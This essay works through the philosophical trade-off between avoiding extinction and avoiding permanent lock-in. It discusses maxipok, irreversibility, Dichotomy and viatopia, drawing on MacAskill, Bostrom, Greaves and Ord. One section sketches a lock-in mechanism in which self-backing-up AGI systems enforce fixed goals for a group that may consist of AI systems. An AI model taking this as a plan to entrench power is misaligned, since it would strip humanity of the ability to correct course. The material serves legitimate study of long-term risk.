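# Keeping humanity's options open versus maximizing its chance of survival

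## What is the conflict between keeping options open and maximizing survival?

Keeping humanity's options open and maximizing its chance of survival are usually compatible aims. Avoiding a nuclear war, for example, serves both. They conflict when a measure that makes human extinction less likely also permanently fixes values, institutions or power. Somebody then has to weigh the added safety against the lost freedom to change course. This is a problem in moral philosophy and decision theory, but much of its vocabulary comes from economists and environmental lawyers, who met a smaller version of it in disputes over forests and endangered species.

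### The Strong World Government case

In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and Guive Assadi describe a hypothetical case called Strong World Government. In this scenario, advanced bioweapons have given small terrorist groups the ability to kill everyone on Earth, and the world's governments must decide whether to form a strong world government. Forming one would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to 0%. But it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control over citizens, making civilization 5% less valuable at every future time.

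Which choice has the higher expected value, meaning the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability? Write V for the value of the future if humanity survives without the world government, and count extinction as zero. Then:

- Without the world government: 0.99 × V + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99V
- With the world government: 1.00 × 0.95V = 0.95V

The world government is worse by 4% of V. Counting extinction as zero doesn't distort this comparison. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, a survey of how philosophers might define the term, Hilary Greaves (2023) equates the value of humanity's future with what immediate, painless extinction would destroy, so extinction has a value of zero by definition. Other dangers don't change the ranking either if they are equally likely on both paths, because they reduce both values by the same proportion.

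In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Nick Bostrom conservatively estimates that the Earth alone could support at least 10^16 more human lives. If value is proportional to the number of lives, a 1% risk of extinction means losing 100 trillion lives in expectation, and a 5% loss of quality across all 10^16 lives is as bad as losing 500 trillion.

The case supports declining a world government only if the risk from terrorists is small enough. Had the terrorists posed a 10% risk, declining would have been worth 0.90V and accepting 0.95V, so accepting would have been better. The break-even risk in this case is 5%, the largest extra probability of catastrophe at which declining is still as good as accepting.

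In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) considers a biological technology so destructive that a single malicious use could cause a pandemic and kill billions. He argues that it would then be unacceptable for even one state to lack near-perfect means of preventing misuse, and that pervasive surveillance and effective global governance would together protect civilization against most dangers of this kind. But he warns that if a bad ideology took over a world government, it could be "game over for political progress", because the regime might never permit the experiments that would reveal something better. He leaves open whether such surveillance and governance would be desirable on balance.

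### Extinction, existential catastrophe and maxipok

A well-known rule of thumb recommends the world government all the same, and seeing why takes some definitions.

Human extinction is the narrowest of the terms. Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean all intelligent life that originates on Earth, so slowly evolving into another species would not count as extinction. An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or any other event that permanently and drastically reduces how valuable humanity's future could be. Bostrom sorts these events into four classes, one of which is extinction. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never comes close to the greatest technological capability it could feasibly attain. In a flawed realization, it attains that capability, but in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". In subsequent ruination, it reaches that capability with good prospects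 but later loses them permanently.

Greaves gives examples of catastrophes that a concept limited to extinction would miss because humanity survives them, such as a totalitarian regime that takes permanent control of the world and keeps most people in misery, or a nuclear war that leaves a remnant at subsistence level which never rebuilds an advanced civilization. Anyone who fears extinction mainly because of the future it would destroy has much the same reason to fear these outcomes.

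The rule of thumb, which Bostrom calls maxipok, is to make an "OK outcome" as likely as possible. An outcome is OK if it contains no existential catastrophe. Leaving other dangers aside, the probability of an OK outcome is 100% with the world government and 99% without it. Maxipok therefore favours the government, even though that choice has the lower expected value.

The 5% loss doesn't count under maxipok because of how Bostrom defines "irremediably" and "dismally". "Irremediably" means that nobody can feasibly fix the flaw later, and the authoritarian world government meets that condition. "Dismally" means that humanity realizes only a small part of its potential value. A future that realizes 95% is far from dismal, so it counts as OK, and maxipok treats all OK outcomes alike. This is a little awkward for Bostrom, because he stresses in the same paper that persistent inefficiencies add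 up to a very large loss over an astronomically long future. He uses the point to explain why flawed futures can be catastrophes even when nobody dies, but it also applies to a permanent 5% loss.

Bostrom calls maxipok a rule of thumb at best, so one awkward case doesn't refute it. A reader commenting on *Against Maxipok*, a shorter version of the argument that MacAskill and Assadi posted on an online forum, adds that most lock-ins which steer humanity away from the best futures may eliminate more than 90% of the future's value, and so would count as existential catastrophes anyway.

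Maxipok is also easy to confuse with the simpler rule of maximizing the probability of survival and ignoring everything else. MacAskill and Assadi call one version of this rule Max-PS. It concerns the survival of human-originating civilization, so an AI takeover that killed every human would still count as survival, because the machines' civilization would have human origins. Maxipok and Max-PS agree about the published case but disagree once the world government becomes bad enough. In the table below, the extinction risk without the government stays at 1%, and only the harm from the government changes.

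| Loss of future value under the government | Expected value without it | Expected value with it | Survival-only rule | Maxipok | Higher expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.99V | 0.995V | Form it | Form it | Form it |
| 5% | 0.99V | 0.95V | Form it | Form it | Decline |
| 95% | 0.99V | 0.05V | Form it | Decline | Decline |

The quality of the future does matter under maxipok, but only once a loss is drastic enough to count as a catastrophe. Bostrom refers to "a small part" of the attainable value but gives no number for that threshold. A world government that destroyed 40% of the future's value would presumably still count as OK, even though its expected value would be 0.60V compared with 0.99V.

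### Adding irreversibility to the case

In the published case, the loss from living under the world government is fixed and known. The calculation would give the same result if each generation freely chose this slightly worse arrangement and could leave it at any time. The case is good evidence that survival is not all that matters, but it doesn't yet establish that the ability to change course matters. To establish that, it would need to include uncertainty about how good the world government will turn out to be, and no way to leave if it proves disappointing.

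Suppose nobody knows in advance whether the world government will be harmless or make the future 10% worse, and the two outcomes are equally likely. The average loss is still 5%, so if the arrangement is permanent, its expected value is still 0.95V and the governments should still decline.

Now suppose that people can easily dissolve the government, that they will find out within a century which kind they have, and that the danger from bioweapons will have passed by then. They will keep the government if it is harmless and dissolve it if it isn't, so they lose at most one bad century, which matters little in a very long future. The expected value rises to almost 1.00V, compared with 0.99V without the government. The government has the same average faults and the same effect on terrorism as before, and it is now the better choice only because people can get rid of it. Option value is the economists'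 term for the expected value gained by being able to decide later, after learning more.

A committed path, such as the permanent world government, settles values or institutions now, with no possibility of later revision. A flexible path leaves the main decisions open to revision. Doing without a world government is one example. Another might be a world government whose founding treaty lapsed unless the member states renewed it, and MacAskill and Assadi recommend explicit reauthorization clauses for major international laws and treaties.

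The example supports only "might be" because its most generous assumption is that the government would be easy to remove. A bad government is the kind that may refuse to give up power. MacAskill and Assadi describe a dictator whose rule looks temporary at first. The dictator secures power for only 10 years, uses those years to find a way to hold on for 20 more, and within that time gains access to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI with human-level abilities in every area), which makes the rule permanent.

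That story ends in lock-in, by which MacAskill and Assadi mean that civilization reaches a condition it will almost certainly never leave, or enters that condition's basin of attraction. A basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a system drifts into the same resting place, as water anywhere in a valley runs down to the same river. Lock-in can therefore happen well before the final state arrives. MacAskill and Assadi think lock-in is at least as likely as extinction this century. One mechanism they consider is an AGI assigned to enforce a constitution. Such a system could copy itself exactly, store backups in many places, and compare its current goals with the originals. Unlike human rulers, it would not grow old or die.

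*Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organization that studies the long-term effects of AI, argues that some of the most important cases of lock-in involve rulers who could change course at any time but won't. It therefore finds the word "lock-in" misleading, since the word suggests that change is impossible. The essay prefers a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, under which a feature of society is locked in once the uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run has fallen significantly. This definition draws no sharp line between lock-in and ordinary historical influence. It also implies that a civilization could have every physical means of reform and still have few real options, if the only people able to use those means never would.

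### What makes a loss irreversible

The word "irreversible" needs explaining. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, warns that in one sense the idea is useless, because time runs in one direction and so every loss is irreversible. If Jones plays tennis this afternoon, he can never get the afternoon back to work in. If a company delays drilling for oil by five years, it can never go back and supply the oil during those years. Whether an act counts as irreversible therefore depends on how it is described, and any act counts if the description is narrow enough.

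People who worry about irreversible harm must mean something more selective than this. Sunstein suggests that they have two different ideas in mind.

His first conception comes from environmental economics and concerns lost flexibility. When decision-makers lack information and expect to get more of it, they have reason to give something up now to keep a choice open. An investor may buy land with gold in it even though mining would cost too much today, because they can then mine it if the cost falls. In a society where divorce is difficult, people will go to more trouble to keep their freedom before they marry. On this conception, the permanent world government is bad because humanity will learn things about it and be unable to act on them.

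The second conception comes from environmental ethics. Some things are qualitatively distinctive, so any compensation for losing them, however large, is a different kind of thing from what was lost. The extinction of a species of tiger is an example. Sunstein notes that this doesn't make tigers infinitely valuable. People trade such goods against others all the time, and will pay only so much to protect a species. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, applies both conceptions to medicine and public health, with examples including the overuse of antibiotics.

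The two conceptions differ in the world government case. If an exit clause dissolved the government after a century, humanity would regain its political flexibility, but the government might already have ended languages, religions and ways of governing that no later reform could bring back. Expected value calculations handle lost flexibility well but have trouble with distinctive goods like these. Sunstein concedes that people must still make trade-offs under the second conception, which focuses on such goods, but it offers no particular method for making them.

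Irreversibility also comes in degrees. Sunstein observes that it is often more useful to ask how much it would cost to reverse a change, since people can regrow even a lost forest if they spend enough. In what follows, a change is irreversible if undoing it is impossible or prohibitively expensive. An irreversible loss warrants special precautions only if it is also serious. Losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible, Sunstein notes, but nobody takes special precautions to prevent it.

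### Irreversible losses on both sides

Extinction permanently ends every option, including the option of forming a world government later, because nobody is left to reverse it. Anyone who values open options therefore has a strong reason to care about survival, and sometimes a reason to give up a few options to secure it. But some ways of securing survival close most of the options that made it worth having. The governments in MacAskill and Assadi's case can't settle their choice by trying to avoid the irreversible, because refusing carries a 1% chance of an irreversible loss and agreeing makes a smaller but equally permanent loss certain.

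Sunstein finds the same problem in environmental law, where a principle of special precaution against irreversible harm can rule out the same measures it requires. Cutting fossil fuel use protects the climate, but it may also push countries toward nuclear power, which carries irreversible risks of its own, and the money invested in the change cannot be recovered either way. He concludes that we must consider the likelihood and size of the losses on every side.

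Lock-in may be less final than extinction. Humanity could not recover from extinction, but it may have a small chance of recovering from a seizure of power that seems permanent. Greaves points out that an observer shortly after a totalitarian takeover could not know for certain that it would last.

A Forethought essay, however, suggests that preventing extinction might be worth 75% less than it first appears, if the civilizations that replaced ours were as good as a human one. It puts the chance that another species would eventually build a civilization at more than 50% if humans died out and most other mammals did not. It also gives roughly even odds that aliens would one day settle this part of the universe even if nothing on Earth did. With that discount, declining the world government is worth 0.9975V, which makes the 5% loss look worse by comparison. These figures are guesses, and the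 result depends heavily on whether the replacements would be any good. The discount also applies only to value, since a replacement civilization would not preserve humanity's own options.

Bostrom doubts that the governments can count on being free to accept tomorrow if they decline today. International agreements and effective surveillance systems take years or decades to put in place, but an attack might come with only hours or days of warning. If the protection has to be in place before the danger becomes visible, the governments must commit themselves when they know least about what they are committing to. Bostrom considers a compromise in which states build the surveillance system in advance and leave it mostly switched off, but he grants that its mere existence could make oppression more likely.

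Waiting is also riskier if the danger persists. MacAskill and Assadi's 1% risk covers only this century. If it recurred every century, humanity's chance of surviving six centuries would be about 94%, below the 95% of value that the world government preserves, and it would keep falling. A flexible path gives people time to learn, but if it leaves them exposed to a recurring danger, they become steadily less likely to survive to use what they learn.

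## Does preventing existential catastrophe already keep our options open?

Bostrom also wants humanity to keep its options open. In "Keeping our options alive", a section of his 2013 paper, he argues that people who are deeply unsure what is worth wanting should prevent existential catastrophe so that a wiser humanity can work it out later. If he is right, following maxipok will protect nearly every option worth having, and cases like the world government are rare exceptions.

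### Bostrom's argument from moral uncertainty

Suppose a fully reliable genie offers humanity any future it wants, and everybody agrees on one. Bostrom thinks humanity would still face a serious existential risk, because the future that looked best when people chose it might be dismally flawed.

Bostrom treats ignorance about values like ignorance about facts. An empty cave is unsafe to enter if you can't tell whether a lion lives there. Likewise, suppose an event would reduce biodiversity and have no other significant effects, and nobody knows whether biodiversity is valuable for its own sake. If we are sure the event wouldn't be good but unsure whether it would be bad, we have a reason to prefer that it not happen. So he counts some situations as existential risks even though everyone knows what will happen, because nobody knows whether it would be a disaster.

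We may not yet be able to imagine the best futures, let alone choose among them. If so, Bostrom argues, there is great option value in preserving our ability to recognize value and steer toward it, and ideally in improving that ability. The most promising plan is to make sure that a later humanity has great powers and tends to use them wisely. He lists four conditions for the state we should try to reach:

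- (a) far greater intelligence and knowledge, and sounder judgment, than we have now;
- (b) a much better ability to cooperate on problems that involve the whole world;
- (c) much more powerful technology, and more physical resources to use it on;
- (d) values and preferences that the journey has not corrupted, and has if possible improved.

Conditions (b) and (c) give humanity more options. Condition (a) helps people predict what each option would lead to and understand what it would mean for human values, and condition (d) makes people more likely to want to realize those values. The shortest path to the goal isn't necessarily the best one, because a civilization that acquires some technologies before it has enough insight and coordination may be doomed.

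Because humanity could be wrong about morality, Bostrom says in a note that it should ideally acquire the means to end its own existence, in case long and careful deliberation favoured a quick end, which he considers fairly unlikely. He adds that this ability might help only if humanity first became wise enough not to use it by mistake.

The argument gives good reason to think that preventing existential catastrophe is necessary for keeping options open, since an extinct humanity meets none of the four conditions. But maxipok also requires prevention to be roughly sufficient, which the argument doesn't establish. Humanity could avoid every existential catastrophe and still end up with somewhat worse judgment or somewhat more corrupted values than it might have had.

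Suppose the world's leaders can impose a permanent constitution today. It is equally likely to realize 90% or 60% of the future's potential value, V, so its expected value is 0.75V. Alternatively, they can accept an extra 5% risk of extinction, spend a century learning, and then adopt a constitution that is sure to realize 90%. That plan has an expected value of 0.95 × 0.90V, or 0.855V. Maxipok still favours imposing the constitution today, because neither of its possible results is dismal.

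Now suppose the worse result would realize only 5% of V. Imposing the constitution today would then carry a 50% risk of existential catastrophe, so Bostrom's maxipok rule would favour waiting. The rule protects the ability to correct mistakes, but only when the mistakes would be drastic.

### What does humanity's "potential" mean?

In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and explains that losing this potential means "getting locked into a bad set of futures". The set might contain only worlds without humans, only worlds where civilization has collapsed for good, or only unrecoverable dystopias, in which civilization survives in a terrible form with little or no value.

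The set of futures open to humanity can shrink a great deal without becoming bad, so losing options is not the same as existential catastrophe. Whether humanity has lost its potential depends on how we measure potential.

One measure of potential is the value of the best future still possible. Greaves points out that potential measured this way can fall but presumably never rise, since a future that was impossible earlier can't become possible later. For example, if you skip a party where you would have met your soulmate, you may permanently lose the future you would have had together.

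Greaves rejects measuring humanity's potential by the best future still possible, for two reasons. First, almost nothing is strictly impossible, because even an extinct humanity could in principle return, atom for atom, through a quantum fluctuation. Second, and more practically, the measure gives the wrong answer about some dictatorships. She imagines a global totalitarian regime that people have about a 1% chance of overthrowing and that will otherwise last until humanity dies out. The best possible future is as good as before, so by this measure humanity's potential has hardly fallen.

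Another measure is the range of futures that remain open. By this measure, existential catastrophe would be almost the same as losing options, since a permanent world government would count as a large loss even if it governed quite well. But the range can shrink harmlessly. A reliable safeguard against nuclear war removes many possible futures that almost everyone would be glad to lose. If we simply counted open futures, a civilization would also score higher for finding new ways to destroy itself.

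In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) consider a totalitarian regime that humanity has only a slight chance of escaping. Under Bostrom's definition, it is unclear whether the regime's takeover is an existential catastrophe. If we say it isn't, we leave out just the kind of event that people worried about existential risk want to avoid. If we say it is, and humanity later escapes, then the supposedly permanent loss wasn't permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord conclude that potential isn't binary, and define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value.

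If life under the regime is worth nothing and the chance of escape is 1%, Greaves's figure, the takeover reduces expected value from V to 0.01V. If that chance later disappears, expected value falls to zero, which is a second existential catastrophe. If people escape, expected value rises back toward V. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such a gain an existential eucatastrophe, borrowing Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale.

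Greaves also prefers expected value. Ord suggests in a note that potential might instead be the value we should expect if humanity followed the best possible course of action. Greaves objects that many catastrophes are catastrophes because we don't expect people to follow it. For example, a dictator who could restore freedom tomorrow but never will would not reduce this kind of potential.

Expected value is still an imperfect measure of open options. Greaves describes a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century and tortures them all. The sadist then dies, the victims leave no descendants, and after 2200 life returns to normal. If there are enough victims, expected value falls as far as it would if humanity went extinct, yet later generations have as many choices as ever. To exclude such a case, we would have to add that the loss must be permanent.

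People can also lose their options without knowing it. In another of Greaves's examples, an AI-enabled dictatorship is already permanent, but only the ruler's inner circle knows. Everyone else keeps organizing resistance. If we calculate expected value from the public's evidence, much of the future still seems open, though nearly all of it is already closed off.

On the expected value reading, open options count as part of humanity's potential to the extent that they make a good future more likely. But losing them is an existential catastrophe only if the loss is large enough. Greaves suggests that the threshold might be 90% of expected value, though she thinks 50% would also be reasonable. A permanent loss of 40% would not be an existential catastrophe on either threshold, yet it is hard to see why a loss of that size shouldn't matter if expected value is the measure.

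### Are futures either nearly worthless or nearly best?

Ignoring moderate losses would be reasonable if they almost never happened. Bostrom has said that the concept of existential risk is most useful to the extent that likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi make this idea precise in a claim they call Dichotomy. According to Dichotomy, the value of the future clusters strongly around two points, one close to zero and one very high, and nothing we do could move it anywhere else.

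If Dichotomy is true and we can change the odds between the two clusters, then all that matters is ending up in the good one, because improvements within a cluster are too small to matter by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi accept that maxipok would then follow, but they doubt that Dichotomy is true. They suggest that if a dictator took permanent control of the world, the result could fall anywhere between the worst future and the best, depending on what the dictator wanted.

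Bostrom's own defence is that many sufficiently good civilizations would converge on the best course over time. MacAskill and Assadi take this to mean that any civilization good enough to achieve, say, 1% of the possible value would go on to achieve 90%, much as an object passing a planet either escapes or falls all the way in. They reply that powerful people may never learn what is good, or may learn it and not care. An immortal dictator who suspected that moral arguments would be persuasive could avoid hearing them. They also don't expect cultural evolution to force every society into the same form, because people who understood the process could work together to stop it.

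A more careful argument for convergence comes from economics. Suppose people get satisfaction from spending on themselves and on moral causes, but only personal spending quickly runs into diminishing returns. If x is personal spending and y is moral spending, total satisfaction might be 100 × ln(x) + y. An extra dollar then adds 100/x when spent on oneself and always adds 1 when spent on moral causes, so a person spends the first $100 on themselves and the rest on moral causes. With $1,000, 90% goes to moral causes, and with $1 million, 99.99% does. If future people are enormously rich, even those with a weak preference for doing good could spend almost all their resources on it.

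MacAskill and Assadi answer that the preferences without diminishing returns may be the wrong ones. Some people want to live as long as possible, or to collect resources as others collect stamps. If many people each want to be the richest person alive, no amount of resources will satisfy them all. Those who do spend their fortunes on moral goals may be mistaken about what is moral and, for example, build endless temples to their favoured god.

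Convergence is also an awkward defence of maxipok because it depends on keeping options open. A civilization can drift toward better values only if its institutions allow it to change, so anyone who relies on convergence has a reason to oppose lock-in, even lock-in to something fairly good.

A second defence of Dichotomy is that value has an upper limit. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at any one time live free and wonderfully happy lives, animals suffer little, and the natural world has been restored. Few of us would give up this utopia for a gamble with a 99.9% risk of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of something even better. If value levels off at about this level, perhaps almost every future in which humanity survives comes close to the limit.

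In a bounded theory, the value of the world is f(W), where W is the sum of everyone's wellbeing and f is a function that rises with W but never passes a ceiling. One example is tanh, whose ceiling is 1. If the futures we might reach have a W between 2 and 20, they are all worth between 96% and 100% of the maximum, and Dichotomy seems to hold. If they have a W between 0.1 and 3, they are worth anywhere from 10% to 99.5% of it. And if W has already reached 3, a long future can add almost nothing. So the ceiling has to be low enough for most surviving civilizations to approach it, and high enough that we haven't reached it yet.

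Bounded theories also make the value of what we do today depend on how well ancient societies and distant aliens have fared, which MacAskill and Assadi find absurd. And if there are a great many aliens, we can change the total only slightly. Any smooth curve is nearly straight over a small enough range, so someone who thinks value is bounded would then act much like someone who thinks it is unbounded.

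Badness has no obvious limit, since a hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. If goodness stops increasing near the level of the common-sense utopia, but badness keeps growing across all of the roughly 10^22 star systems within reach, then even a tiny chance of the worst future could make humanity's survival bad in expectation. That would be a reason to promote extinction, contrary to maxipok.

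The third defence, which MacAskill and Assadi call "extremity of the best", is the claim that the best use of resources is far better than almost any other likely use. They call this best use "valorium". If pleasure is all that matters, for example, valorium might be whatever kind of computer produces the most pleasure per unit of energy. A civilization that makes valorium creates an enormously good future, and any other civilization creates almost no value by comparison. In their precise version, ordinary uses must average less than a thousandth of the value of the best uses.

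We need to know how the best use of matter compares with the uses that future people are likely to choose. We can't infer this from the fact that almost all possible arrangements of matter are worthless, because people don't choose arrangements at random. General Motors makes working cars even though almost no possible arrangement of matter is one.

There is little evidence on whether some experiences are a thousand times more intense than others. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one preliminary survey, over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense, but twice is far less than a thousand times. Research on perception suggests that such large differences are unlikely, since the sensation of light, sound or weight grows only with the logarithm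 of the stimulus.

MacAskill and Assadi also suggest asking whether you would rather have ten years as good as the best moments of your life, or a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience and otherwise ten years of nothing in particular. Most people would presumably choose the guaranteed ten years, which suggests that they don't think the best possible experience is a thousand times better than the best they have known. But we didn't evolve to be happy, and we may be unable to imagine how good an experience could be. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic about this defence.

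### Divided resources and uncertainty

Their next objection applies even if extremity of the best is true. Different groups may control different parts of the universe. If one group makes valorium with 30% of the resources and the rest waste theirs, the future achieves about 30% of its possible value, which is far from either cluster. Raising that group's share to 31% would add 1% of the maximum possible value without preventing any existential catastrophe.

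This works best if there are few groups. With thousands of independent groups, good and bad choices would tend to average out, and nearly every surviving future might be worth about the same. The main task would then again be to avoid extinction before the division. But the groups might not be independent, because they might all inherit their values from the same few countries or companies. In that case, changing those values before the division would shift the average.

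MacAskill and Assadi's other general objection is that we are too uncertain to rely on Dichotomy. Suppose you think Dichotomy is as likely to be true as false, and that if it is false, the value of the future is equally likely to fall anywhere between worthless and the best possible. You should then give a 40% chance to a future worth between 10% and 90% of the maximum, so your overall view is not dichotomous.

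MacAskill and Assadi admit that this argument is too quick. If the best futures would be vastly better on the theories that support Dichotomy, those theories could dominate the calculation even if they are unlikely to be true. Whether they do depends on how we compare value between moral theories, and philosophers don't agree on a method. None of the methods that MacAskill and Assadi consider gives bounded theories an advantage, but some give one to Extremity of the best. One such method treats a stubbed toe as equally bad on every theory and measures everything else against it.

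MacAskill and Assadi reply that giving theories extra weight for their high stakes has no natural stopping point. If a theory on which the best use is 1,000 times better deserves extra weight, then a theory on which it is 100,000 times better deserves more. To prevent the second theory from dominating, we would have to be over 100 times more confident in the first, and they don't think anyone could be, given how little we know. The same reasoning then favors a theory on which the best use is ten billion times better, and so on, so the expected value never converges. I think this is a good reply to anyone who defends Dichotomy by appealing to high stakes, but Dichotomy could still be likely for reasons unrelated to the stakes.

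### Cotton-Barratt's defence of maxipok

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who wrote the 2015 paper with Ord, was the forum reader who thought that most lock-ins are existential catastrophes anyway. His remarks contain two objections (*All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*).

One objection is that MacAskill and Assadi argue against a stronger principle than the one Bostrom proposed, and a single exception is enough to refute it. Their "precisified" maxipok holds that, in the decisions that matter most for the long-term future, any action that is near-best overall is also close to near-best at reducing existential risk. For example, an action that achieves 90% of the greatest possible overall benefit might have to achieve at least 88% of the greatest possible benefit from reducing existential risk.

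Cotton-Barratt says he might not have accepted such a principle even when he broadly believed in maxipok. In his view, a rule of thumb isn't true or false, but gives good answers more or less often than the other rules people might use. Before giving up maxipok, he would want proof that something better exists and practical guidance for finding it. He grants that MacAskill and Assadi suggest some alternatives, such as delaying irreversible decisions, but he doesn't think they show that pursuing these would do more good in expectation than following maxipok.

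His other objection replaces Dichotomy with a weaker claim, that most harmful lock-ins would reduce the future's value by over 90%. If that is true, maxipok already covers those lock-ins. He accepts that there are exceptions, such as a universe split evenly between a civilization that uses its half well and one that doesn't.

This is easier to defend than Dichotomy. It requires the best futures to be about ten times better than the usual locked-in ones, and the thought experiment about ten years of bliss has no bearing on whether a factor of ten is plausible. It could also make maxipok a good guide to where most of the danger lies. Suppose that 80% of possible lock-ins would leave 5% of the future's value and the other 20% would leave 60%. The first kind would then account for about 90% of the expected loss.

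But maxipok would still be a poor guide to the remaining lock-ins, which include most of the hard choices between safety and flexibility. We don't need a new principle to reject a world government that would destroy 95% of the future's value to remove a 1% risk of extinction. The hard cases are lock-ins that provide real safety but cause a moderate, permanent loss of value. Even if Cotton-Barratt is right about most lock-ins, these would be among his exceptions.

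### Could anything short of extinction be permanent?

All of this assumes that a lock-in would last. MacAskill and Assadi call the view that it wouldn't "persistence skepticism". It holds that the effects of everything except the extinction of human-originating civilization eventually fade, including those of world wars, global dictatorships and radical cultural change. If that is true, keeping humanity's options open requires only survival, because people will sooner or later escape any lock-in.

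Simple arithmetic gives some reason to doubt that lock-in would be permanent. A regime with a 1% chance of collapsing each year has only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting a thousand years. To have even odds of lasting a million years, it would need an annual risk of collapse below about 1 in 1.4 million. Bostrom similarly argues that the longer the period we consider, the more likely it is that something will change a civilization that has stopped developing, for better or worse. Anyone who believes in permanent lock-in has to explain how a regime could become so much more stable than any in history.

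MacAskill and Assadi offer two explanations. The first is the AGI-enforced constitution, an idea they take from Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman. It would work roughly as follows:

1. A group gains enough power that no rival can overthrow it. The group might consist of humans or of AI systems.
2. It writes down the laws or goals that it wants to preserve, and assigns AGI systems to enforce them.
3. The systems keep backups in many places, so that no single accident or attack can destroy them all.
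4. If their goals drift away from those of the stored originals, they reload an original.

Each step removes one of the ways regimes have usually ended. Rulers die, their successors want different things, and officials lose faith or change sides. Bostrom adds that ubiquitous surveillance and chemically manipulating people's brains might make a regime impossible to overthrow.

The fourth step seems the least secure to me. An AI system that keeps learning may come to understand a word in its constitution, such as "citizen" or "harm", differently from the people who wrote it, even if the text stays the same. Reloading the original system would undo the drift but might discard what the system had learned about new threats. The designers would need a way to update its knowledge without changing how it applied its goals.

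The second explanation is that the first division of space might last indefinitely. Once widespread settlement becomes possible, perhaps soon after AGI, different groups may claim different star systems. MacAskill and Assadi think it plausible that a group could defend its system even against a much better-resourced attacker, in which case nobody could take territory by force. The distances are enormous, and aiming at anything across light-years is difficult. Defenders could also surround themselves with protective dust clouds, or credibly threaten to destroy whatever the attacker hoped to gain.

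This would fix how much each group owns, but not what the group does with it. Even if its borders were secure against invaders, a group could have a revolution, or the settlers' grandchildren could change their minds. MacAskill and Assadi say that values and systems of government would be locked in along with territory, but each group would probably also need something like the AGI-enforced constitution for that to happen.

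Neither mechanism has been tried, and some people who take lock-in seriously concede that the case for it is incomplete. The Cold Takes blog post *Weak point in "most important century"* discusses the idea that AI could produce societies that remain stable for billions of years. It calls the main discussion of this idea "pretty hand-wavy" and notes that no in-depth technical report supports it, linking instead to informal notes by the physicist Riedel. MacAskill and Assadi's estimate that lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction is also a judgment rather than a result derived from a model.

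Even if the sceptics are right, their view supports Max-PS, the narrower survival-only rule, rather than maxipok. Max-PS counts even an AI takeover as survival. MacAskill and Assadi point out that someone who followed it would therefore have no reason to work on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals we intend). In *The Precipice*, however, Ord ranks alignment as the highest priority.

We also don't have to be certain that a loss would be permanent to take it into account. In the world government case, a permanent 5% loss outweighs a 1% risk of extinction. If there is only a 10% chance that the loss would be permanent, and it would otherwise fade quickly, the expected loss is 0.5% and the governments should accept the arrangement. The expected loss equals the extinction risk when the chance of permanence is 20%.

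## What would a flexible intermediate state look like?

Maxipok is a rule about what to avoid, so anyone who rejects it still needs something to aim for. In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill (2026) proposes viatopia ("by way of this place"), an intermediate state that would leave society well placed to reach a near-best future, even though nobody yet knows what such a future would be like. Similarly, a teenager with no career in mind still has good reason to get an education.

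MacAskill wrote the essay because some of the world's largest companies are trying to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans in every domain), and he thinks almost nobody has described a good society that might follow. But the concept would apply equally well to a civilization without AI.

He defines viatopia precisely in a footnote. Let B be the value of a best feasible outcome, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. A society is a viatopia if its expected value is at least 0.5B. The expected value is based on the probabilities that a very intelligent and well-informed observer would assign, so people could live in a viatopia without knowing it, or wrongly believe they had reached one.

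Surprisingly, this definition doesn't require flexibility. Compare three societies:

- A permanent constitution carries no risk of extinction and is certain to achieve 0.6B. Its expected value is 0.6B, so it qualifies.
- An open society has a 30% risk of extinction and will otherwise achieve 0.9B. Its expected value is 0.63B, so it also qualifies.
- Another open society faces no risk of extinction but will probably waste its opportunities, and its expected value is 0.4B. It doesn't qualify.

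The permanent constitution doesn't fit the idea of a waystation well, because it will never lead to a near-best future. In an interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours a month later, MacAskill said that a near-best future is at least 90% as good as the best we could have. For people who doubt that value can be measured numerically, he also defines a viatopia as a society with a very high probability of leading to a near-best outcome and a very low probability of leading to an astronomically bad one. Neither the permanent constitution nor the society with a 30% risk of extinction meets this definition. Under both definitions, flexibility is valuable only because it helps a society reach a good future.

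### Utopians and piecemeal engineers

MacAskill contrasts viatopianism with two older approaches. Utopians try to identify the ideal society and then build it. MacAskill objects that people have always been bad at identifying it. Philosophers and novelists since Plato have described scores of perfect societies that now look dystopian, and he expects our own attempts to look just as bad to later generations. A utopian with access to superintelligence might give it control of the world and instruct it to pursue one moral theory, such as classical utilitarianism.

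David Mathers, a reader who replied to MacAskill, asks why people who can't describe utopia should be any better at describing viatopia. The education analogy provides part of an answer, because people who disagree about where they want to end up often agree about how to prepare. A future surgeon and a future novelist both need to learn to read. Mistakes about an intermediate state should also do less harm than mistakes about utopia, but only if people can move on from it. If they can't, they will be stuck in a badly chosen final state.

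The other approach is to solve the most urgent problems one at a time, without an overall vision. The philosopher Karl Popper called this "piecemeal engineering", and decades later the futurist Kevin Kelly called it "protopianism". MacAskill compares it to a hill-climbing algorithm, which always takes a small step upward, even when the only way to reach a higher hill is to go down first.

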